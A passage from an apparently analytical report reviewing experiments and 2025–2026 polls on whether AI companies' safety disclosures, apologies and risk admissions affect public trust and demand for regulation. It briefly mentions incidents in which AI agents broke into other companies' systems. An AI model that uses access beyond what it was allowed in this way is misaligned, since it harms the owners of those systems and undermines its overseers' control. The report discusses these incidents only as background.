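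Dubach also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. This follows only if rivals can win business by being less strict, as the dispute with the Defense Department suggests they sometimes can. If safety wins the contracts, rivals should copy it faster. A stronger objection is that the thesis can justify almost any increase in Anthropic's speed, since each one keeps the company at the frontier. Dubach proposes comparing how quickly capabilities and safety practices spread between companies, and judged in 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is useful but rough, because the two have no common unit of measurement.

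More recent models add users and regulators as players with their own interests. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to do their job properly. More successful strategies spread through each group over time. Careful regulation is expensive, so regulators without an incentive neglect it. Developers then cut corners, and users stop trusting them. The model shows two ways to avoid this outcome. Governments can reward regulators who do good work, which helps as long as the systems are not too risky for users. Or users can trust AI only when they see that its regulators are effective, which works if regulation is not too expensive.

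The second solution requires users to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is hard. Nataliya Balabanova and colleagues tried to relax this requirement in a 2025 paper that adds the media to the model. Journalists and commentators investigate developers or regulators, and users follow their recommendations. Good commentary can then partly substitute for formal regulation, but it also costs money to produce. If nobody pays for expensive investigations, commentators have no reason to do them well, and users end up following the advice of people who know no more than they do.

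## Experiments on whether admitting risk raises or lowers trust

Experiments can measure how customers react to bad news, which economists have to assume in their models. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of an announcement and compare their answers, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the wording. Very few of these experiments concern AI developers, and most of the evidence is about vaccines, company scandals and nuclear power.

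### Acceptance and trust

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether health authorities should be open about a vaccine's faults. They recruited more than 13,000 Americans and Danes and registered their plans before collecting data. Some participants read vague, reassuring statements about a vaccine. Others read specific facts about it, favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others.

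The unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. The vague statements did not make people more willing, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that openness increased support for the vaccine when the facts were neutral or favourable, so it was the bad news that put people off rather than the openness.

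Disclosing a product's risks can make people less willing to accept it but more trusting of whoever disclosed them. Someone who learns of a vaccine's side effect from the authorities has a new reason to avoid the vaccine, but has also seen them volunteer unfavourable information, which suggests they would do so again. Michael Bang Petersen called this kind of hesitancy "reason-based" and pointed out that the authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. Hesitancy is harder to address when it comes from suspicion of the authorities, because they would be the ones giving the explanation.

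The extra trust is most useful later, when the speaker has good news. A customer might think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model has a serious flaw before the developer reports finding none. That report lowers the chance to about 2% if the customer believes the developer would have reported nine out of ten such flaws, but only to about 15% if the customer believes it would have reported three out of ten. A candid developer can therefore reassure people more than an evasive one can, but it first has to survive the sales it loses by being candid. A company that is short of money may care less about its credibility next year than a health authority cares about its credibility in the next pandemic.

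Petersen and colleagues measured what people said they would do, so their results do not show how many would have turned down a real appointment. Nor do they show how long the extra trust would have lasted. Readers might also be quicker to see candour as a sales tactic when it comes from a company than when it comes from authorities with no product to sell.

A British trial found a weaker effect. According to The Communication Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults in April 2021 to read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines. They compared a persuasive message from the National Health Service's website with text that balanced risks against benefits, disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that the balanced approach did not make the message any less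 trustworthy, and that people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. This suggests that an organisation facing a sceptical audience can be candid without losing much trust, even if it doesn't gain much.

Some vaccine-hesitant people also blame poor communication for their scepticism. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, of whom almost 35% said that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group complained of missing information, and 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people may not know why they became sceptical, or may give a reason that sounds more respectable than the real one. Still, companies whose safety reports run to hundreds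 of pages should be concerned that so many people complained of incomprehensible communication.

Admitting uncertainty can also do harm. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that there was no link between vaccines and autism. Nautilus reported that the CDC then changed its website to say that this claim was not evidence-based because studies had not ruled out a link. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that researchers tested the change with American data and concluded that such small changes of wording can greatly affect how people see vaccines and the authorities.

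The two results are compatible because Petersen's participants learned about a vaccine's real drawbacks, while the CDC raised a doubt that the evidence did not support. No study can rule out every possibility, so "not ruled out" can describe a serious danger or a negligible one. AI developers use the same phrase about their models, and few readers can tell which they mean.

Researchers have not found a general rule about admitting uncertainty. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024) reviewed earlier work and found that some studies favoured it, while others showed that it caused confusion and made people doubt the authorities' competence. In some studies the effect depended on the country, the issue and the stage of the crisis, and others found few clear patterns.

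### Breaking bad news first

Lawyers have a tactic called stealing thunder, which means revealing a weakness in their own case before the other side can. In 1993 the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on mock jurors and found that a damaging fact did less harm when the side it damaged revealed it first. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen had participants read about a crisis at an organisation that either the organisation or someone else had revealed. Participants found the organisation more credible when it broke the news itself, and the more credible they found it, the less severe they thought the crisis was.

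One explanation is that people expect an organisation to hide its failures, so they give it credit for admitting them. Another is that a scandal seems like old news when journalists report it after the organisation has already announced it. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe found in 2012 that an organisation could protect its reputation by simply giving the facts if it spoke first, but needed to add something like an apology if someone else broke the story.

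The benefit depends on the audience taking the admission at face value. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it was a tactic. AI developers have many critics who are ready to make the same accusation, including some who describe the companies' warnings as marketing.

These experiments also compare disclosing a problem first with being caught. A company can often also say nothing and hope that nobody finds out. If exposure would lower its reputation by 10 points and confession would lower it by 6, a company that cares only about its reputation will confess when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 60%. The chance is likely to be that high when the company's models have broken into somebody else's systems, because the victims may notice. It is much less likely to be that high for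 a fault in an internal filter. Anthropic's admission that one of its filters had an eleven-month gap is therefore hard to explain as stealing thunder, unless the company expected a leak or an outside review to reveal the gap.

### Apology and denial

Once an accusation is public, the best response depends on whether it concerns competence or integrity. Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks showed this in two experiments published in 2004. Participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. In some versions the accountant had supposedly not known the tax rules well enough, and in others had supposedly broken them on purpose. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

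An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial restored more when the accusation was dishonesty. A likely reason is that people judge competence and honesty differently. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so someone who admits one and promises to learn from it can still seem competent. But most people think that only a dishonest person would cheat on purpose, so a confession of cheating convinces them that the person is dishonest, while a denial leaves some doubt.

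Kim and his colleagues also tested what happens when evidence turns up later, and found that lying about serious misconduct can backfire. Accountants who had apologised kept more trust than those who had denied responsibility if the evidence showed they were guilty, but less if it showed they were innocent. In a 2007 study, the same researchers found that declining to comment did about as badly as denial when the accusation was incompetence and about as badly as apology when it was dishonesty.

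These results give AI companies a reason to present their failures as mistakes. A developer that says its safeguards missed a jailbreak is admitting limited competence at a task everyone finds difficult. A developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework has a more serious problem, because an apology would confirm that it did not keep its word. Observers may disagree about whether a failure is one of competence or honesty. Anthropic described a failure of competence when it blamed a misconfiguration for its models' break-ins, but the critics who objected to its letter to Congress questioned its honesty.

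The experiments are less informative about what a company should volunteer, because the accountant was responding to an accusation, whereas AI developers often admit to things nobody has accused them of. Participants were also judging one stranger they had just met on video. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, distinguishes benevolence from ability and integrity as grounds for trust. People may still wonder whether a skilled and truthful company cares what happens to them.

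### Bad news and good news

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and rate how much each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. Students said falsified records or a cover-up would reduce their trust a great deal, while most good news, such as a year without problems, would raise it only slightly. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

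Slovic offered several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident is a definite event, while safety consists of many days without one. People also tend to believe sources of bad news more than sources of good news. And distrust persists because people who distrust a plant avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

Later tests confirmed the pattern but found exceptions. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food in 2004, and bad news again had more effect than good. This was partly because people who already disliked the technology gave more weight to news against it, but people with middling views also reacted more to bad news. George Cvetkovich and colleagues found in 2002 that people who trusted an industry reacted less negatively to bad news about it. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the difference in effect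 between bad and good news was smaller for information about general policies than for reports of particular events.

AI developers therefore face a disadvantage if people already distrust the technology, as one American experiment suggests they do. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 adults read about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating, half about AI advances and half about other scientific work in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. But the two groups read about different discoveries, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. For example, the AI text on dating was about romance with chatbots, which many people would find off-putting in any case.

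Slovic's students rated events, and mostly did not compare different ways of learning about the same event. The finding that bad news outweighs good may therefore not conflict with Petersen's results, though it seems to imply that a safety report full of bad news should destroy trust. When a company reports its own accident, the accident lowers trust and the candour may raise it. Petersen's results suggest that candour can have the larger effect when the news is a known drawback of a useful product. A serious accident that the company could have prevented probably lowers trust more than candour raises it.

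The asymmetry also suggests that companies will not gain much trust by advertising good intentions. Dario Amodei made a similar point about AI companies in August 2026, saying that most people found the promise that AI would cure cancer deceptive, and that the way to win back trust was to actually cure it (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is plausible, although in Slovic's experiment, giving outsiders power over the plant raised trust more than a good safety record did.

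### Voluntary action and demand for rules

A company's safety measures can also affect whether people want the government to regulate it. According to the theory of pre-emption, modest voluntary measures can prevent stricter laws. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in 2019 with experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules in the United States: voters, activists and government officials. They told some participants that companies had joined a voluntary environmental programme and then asked about binding regulation.

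Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect is striking among activists and officials, who should know more than most voters about the limits of such programmes. It was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Safety frameworks published by all the leading AI developers might therefore weaken demand for a law more than one careful company's framework could. The researchers saw a limit to this strategy, because it is hard to get every company to join.

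The result may not carry over fully to AI. People have decades of experience with pollution and laws against it, but many have no settled view of what an AI law should require. Voluntary measures might therefore satisfy them more easily, or announcements about unfamiliar safeguards might have no effect on them.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, are closer to the subject, although they did not test pre-emption. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Putting safety rather than innovation first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Putting governments rather than companies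 in charge had only about a quarter of that effect.

The preference for government control also varied. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured it, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across the seven countries as a whole, people had no clear preference about who should control AI in the workplace. Since people cared more about safety than about who provides it, voluntary measures might satisfy many of them if they believed the measures worked.

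Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trusting technology companies and opposing regulation. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a company could become more trusted without reducing support for rules. People may trust a company and still want it regulated.

Messages about AI can nonetheless change people's views on regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans that tested messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made participants more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. These messages described AI's benefits and did not mention voluntary restraint. A company that wanted to avoid rules might therefore do as well by praising its products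 as by adopting safeguards.

### Disclosing the use of AI

A larger group of experiments tests what happens when people admit to using AI in their work. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with the grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less.

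Trust fell whether disclosure of AI use was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, though still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to reduced legitimacy, meaning people were less inclined to see the work as done in a proper and expected way. They also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, which matches the research on stealing thunder and means the results do not simply favor secrecy.

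The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to read short news articles that AI had helped to write. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line disclosure. The other group's disclosure was a paragraph that included a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a human editor had checked the work, and an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six participants who had not noticed a disclosure, leaving 34.

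| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Share willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, and only for lifestyle articles. The overall drop in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant for articles that AI had largely written. There were so few readers that these results could have changed if a handful of them had decided differently. Every reader saw the articles without disclosure first, so boredom or growing suspicion may have contributed to the decline.

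Twenty-two of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it was the version that lowered trust. Several suggested a short notice with more detail a click away. A system card could work this way, with a plain summary for most readers and test results for experts, as long as the summary included the worst findings.

These results don't apply directly to AI developers. A professor who discloses using AI to grade essays is admitting that it did work students expected a person to do, which raises questions about effort and authorship. When a developer discloses a jailbreak, it is describing a fault in a product that everyone already knows is AI, so the concern is how dangerous the fault is and how well the company is managing it.

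Other experiments support this distinction. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge summaries of research papers. Participants could not reliably tell which summaries AI had written, but their beliefs about this affected their ratings. They rated summaries written by a person and edited by AI highest. An earlier experiment that the paper reviews found that people rated identical texts much more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". These experiments measured reactions to who did the work, which are separate from reactions to a company's frankness about risks.

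The wording of a disclosure may be more relevant to developers. *How to Disclose?* (2026) examines what happened when a crowdfunding platform began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Potential backers responded better to specific, factual statements than to promotional ones. Specific statements made creators seem more competent and reduced suspicion that they were exaggerating their use of AI to attract money. A developer that praises its own responsibility while admitting a risk may lose some of the benefit of the admission.

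### Experiments on AI companies

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI developer admits a jailbreak, or compared a developer's own safety claims with an auditor's. The closest is Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho's *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025). In February 2024 they asked 600 people in Singapore to read short descriptions of imaginary AI companies and grade how much they trusted each one. Each participant graded 40 companies, and the researchers discarded the first 13 as practice. A company with the worst description on every point received a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much the grade rose when the descriptions were better.

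| Description of the company | Added to its grade |
|---|---|
| Fully explains how its technology works | 1.82 |
| Explains it selectively | 0.87 |
| Considers the benefits to society and acts on customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| Considers the benefits but ignores feedback | 0.69 |
| Follows international industry standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards instead of its own | 0.47 |
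| Makes technology that works in many complex environments | 0.14 |

Explaining the technology had the largest effect, about 13 times as large as making it work in more situations. Participants also gave lower grades to companies that followed only their own standards. This result is a bad sign for safety frameworks, which companies write for themselves, and it agrees with Slovic's finding about the citizens' board.

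But the participants read only that the company provided an explanation. They never saw one, so they couldn't learn anything from it that might lower their trust. Petersen's participants did learn something unpleasant about the vaccine, as readers of a real system card might about a model. The descriptions in the Singapore experiment were also bare lists that varied in a few obvious ways, so after grading several, participants could probably guess which answers sounded best. The experiment shows that people in Singapore like the idea of an open AI company, but not that they would trust one more after reading about its failures.

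Warnings inside the product have had little effect on overall trust. In a test reported in *Safety Nudges* (2026), people used chatbots that displayed warnings about possible risks. Afterwards they gave lower estimates of how often chatbots are correct, but their overall trust fell by only 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. The warnings seem to have made people check individual answers more carefully without changing their view of chatbots in general. That would be a good outcome, since it is roughly what O'Neill meant by well-placed trust. However, the test compared two periods, so other things may also have changed, and the questions were about chatbots, not the companies that make them.

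In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence that talk of extinction does not distract people from present-day problems, which companies are often accused of trying to do. The experiments did not test whether a warning from a company's own chief executive raises or lowers trust in the company.

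The advantage of breaking bad news first is the older result most likely to apply to AI developers. It appeared in courtrooms and company crises, and the experiments on AI use found something similar. Petersen's result is less certain to apply, because a vaccine's side effects mostly affect the person who takes it, while a jailbreak may let a stranger harm people who never used the product. Those people aren't customers who can refuse to buy, so they may react to the news by demanding regulation.

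A fairly cheap experiment on public trust in AI developers could settle much of this. Researchers could describe the same jailbreak to every participant and vary who revealed it (the developer, a journalist or a government tester), how much harm it could do, and whether an independent evaluator had confirmed the fix. They would need to ask separately about trust in the company, willingness to use its model and support for regulation, and repeat the questions some weeks later.

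## What polls show about trust in AI companies

Researchers have run few experiments on AI companies, but pollsters have often asked the public about them. Most people in the United States and Britain distrust or dislike the companies. It is much harder to tell from polls whether anything a company published caused this.

### How much people trust AI companies

In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15% of them trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. No institution in the survey had a lower share. The figure was 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

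Anthropic sponsored the survey, and a sponsor can influence the choice of questions and published results. That matters little for the 15% figure, which is unfavorable to AI companies, but more for answers that support policies Anthropic was already promoting, such as independent safety testing. The other 85% don't necessarily all distrust AI companies, because they include people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question. The question was also about who should make decisions, and someone may believe what a developer publishes about its tests but still not want it to decide how the world uses AI.

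Other questions have produced similar answers. In February 2026 Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or none, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. This question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it measures trust in developers less directly.

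Three polls in September 2026 followed a summer of accidents and a call from several developers to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults a few days later, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that the 2,051 Americans YouGov polled for the network tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves.

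In Britain, YouGov compared AI companies with other industries in autumn 2026. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, against 50% for Big Tech, 52% for arms makers and 64% for social media firms. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

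Americans' views of AI companies were more balanced when the question was about good and harm. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the good and harm done by several industries. The table leaves out respondents who saw equal amounts of each.

| Industry | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 31% |
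| AI companies | 27% | 37% |
| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 40% |
| Social media companies | 16% | 51% |
| Tobacco companies | 7% | 75% |

AI companies have about the same standing as oil companies on this measure. Many people who distrust AI companies' leaders must therefore think the companies do at least as much good as harm.

Figures from other countries mostly concern AI in general or the governments that regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* collects several. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 48% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, up from 47% a year earlier. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest figure, 31%, while Singapore had 81% and Indonesia 76%, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion in South-East Asia.

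Pew also asked people in 25 countries which powers they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An American developer that wants to reassure foreign customers might therefore gain more from a European regulator's approval than from an American one's.

### Whether people tell companies apart

Every year Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of 100 companies. As Axios (2026) explains, Harris first asked 6,226 Americans which companies had the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to list the 100 most visible. It then asked another 18,523 people to each rate three companies they knew at least somewhat well, using seven aspects of reputation. About 325 people rated each company.

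Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic scores within a point of each other, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, a gap that had been one point in 2024.

Many people had never heard of Anthropic, so the difference of 53 places may overstate how differently the public sees the two companies. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) showed a list of companies to 2,187 registered voters in March 2026. Google was familiar to 96%, OpenAI to 74%, Anthropic to 47% and xAI to 15%. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so few people were ticking names at random. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic,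 and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school.

A trust ranking can mislead if it leaves out people who don't know a company. Suppose half the public knows company A and gives it an average trust score of 80, while the other half would give it 60 if they learned about it. Everyone knows company B and gives it an average of 72. A leads by 80 to 72 in a poll that counts only people who know each company, but if everyone knew both, A's average would fall to 70 and B would lead.

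Harris weights the raters of each company to match the adult population. This helps if, for example, too many of them are graduates, but it cannot correct for whatever made only some graduates take an interest in Anthropic. People who follow AI closely enough to know the company may like AI more. Customer surveys have the same problem. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Claude had the highest satisfaction score of any AI assistant in Britain between March and July 2026, but YouGov calculated the score from current and former users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 6% of US adults used Claude in February 2026, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

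Anthropic did much worse in a poll that did not restrict its questions to people who knew the company. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters, more of whom had a negative than a positive view of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%. Veleonis, a consultancy, advises business leaders on public opinion, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise a lack of trust.

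Even in that survey, voters had a less negative view of Dario Amodei (a net rating of −33) than of OpenAI's Sam Altman (−51). People who can tell the companies apart probably do prefer Anthropic, but they are a minority. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over a model's safety, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to judge it. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

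These results fit the theory that companies in an industry share a reputation. Publishing an unusually frank risk report is unlikely to earn an AI developer the trust of people who have never heard of the company.

### Whether trust moved after statements and incidents

Several events in 2026 could have changed people's minds about AI companies. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April because of its hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and several developers called for a slowdown in September. The best way to test the effect of these events is to compare answers to a question asked in the same words before and after them. Two Quinnipiac polls allow this comparison, and The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* covers the earlier one.

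| Pollster and question | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Quinnipiac: would oppose a new data centre in their community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) | +7 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
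| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | −4 |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise may be sampling error. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). The Quinnipiac polls have margins of about 3.5 points, so a difference between two of them has to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Opposition to data centres rose by more than that, so these polls can detect a real change in opinion over six months. Quinnipiac found no such change in how many people expected harm from AI, despite the events of the summer.

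This is fairly good evidence that the summer's events did not cause a sharp turn against AI. It is weaker evidence about trust in AI companies, which the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos questions in the table did not measure. Gallup's question is closer to measuring that trust, but it is about all businesses, and the two surveys were a year apart.

Longer trends also give little sign that safety statements were responsible. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, largely before any developer had published a safety framework. Among people under 30, concern kept rising, but the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.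 Gallup found that their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, a much larger drop than the national average. Worry about jobs is a more obvious explanation for these changes among young people than system cards are, though neither poll can rule out other causes.

Polls are hard to compare when different shares of respondents are undecided. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 16% chose "not sure". In September, 64% told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nearly everyone in that poll picked one of the three speeds on offer. Opinion could therefore have moved in either direction between the two polls, even though the 63% and 64% figures are almost the same.

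The Harris ranking cannot supply the missing data for individual companies. Anthropic first appeared in it in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), so it has no earlier score. OpenAI was also 68th in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), but a large gap between the parties has opened since then. Harris finished its 2026 ratings on 3 March, before any of the events above. Anthropic plans to repeat the Anthropic Public Record survey and describes the first round as a baseline, so a second round should help.

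### What polls cannot show

People have to hear a safety statement before it can affect their trust. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That figure is self-reported, and a call from several famous executives gets far more coverage than a system card. Someone can follow that news without learning anything about how a particular company tests its models.

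Polls are also weak evidence of why people trust or distrust AI companies. Hale reported that 34% of Britons who used AI daily had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 76% of those who did not use it. Using AI may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may refuse to use their products. Age and occupation could also affect both AI use and opinions of the companies. The Anthropic Public Record found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting of AI companies, but Anthropic acknowledged that early adopters may differ from other people to begin with.

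Distrust does not predict AI use very well. Pew found that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while more people expected AI to harm society than to benefit it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. In the Verasight survey, 55% said they did not trust AI tools to give accurate information, but only 24% said they never used them. Some of these users may have no choice, because their employer expects them to use AI or their search engine shows AI answers automatically.

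Low trust may also have little to do with safety as AI developers usually discuss it. In the Anthropic Public Record, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and people worried more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and to replace human workers. A developer could prove that its safeguards were excellent without addressing either suspicion, which is a reason to expect risk reports to have only small effects, even on people who read them.

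### What people say they want

The Anthropic Public Record asked Americans to choose the three things that would do most to ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing development for the sake of safety got 27%. The question did not mention trust, but the answers suggest which safeguards people think are missing.

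Liability is useful to people who cannot check a company's claims, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, whether or not anyone reads its reports. People seem to want someone outside the company to have power over it, as did the students in Paul Slovic's experiment, who valued a citizens' board that could close a nuclear plant.

Support for independent testing is very high when pollsters ask about it directly. In the Verasight survey, 89% wanted to require companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted outside evaluators to review those systems before release. A smaller majority, 81%, would let the federal government block the release of a system it found risky. These questions mentioned no drawbacks, which makes the precautions easier to support. But Quinnipiac University Poll's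 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and according to Claims Journal, a vast majority supported them even if they slowed development.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, so many people wanted both. When Reuters/Ipsos asked respondents to choose, 73% preferred safe and responsible development and 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. But CBS News found that very few people wanted AI to stop, partly because most thought the country needed it to compete.

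Many Americans distrust the government but would still rather have it regulate AI than leave the decisions to AI companies. In the Anthropic Public Record, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Veleonis reported that 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation, while 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies.

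Researchers disagree about whether people who trust AI companies are less supportive of regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while those with more trust in government were more inclined to support them. Lundgren and Tallberg's later study of seven countries found no link between trust in AI companies and support for regulation.

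The type of regulation may explain part of the difference. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, which are more drastic measures than safety rules. In the Anthropic Public Record, the heaviest users trusted AI companies more than other Americans did and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped, but 74% of them still wanted government involvement, slightly above the national figure. If trust reduces support for slowing AI, a company that earned more trust might face less pressure to pause but still face demands for oversight.

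Companies gain little trust at present by proposing regulation. In a Verasight poll, only 9% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by blocking competition, and 15% thought both motives mattered equally. The remaining 33% were not sure, so companies might still persuade some of them.

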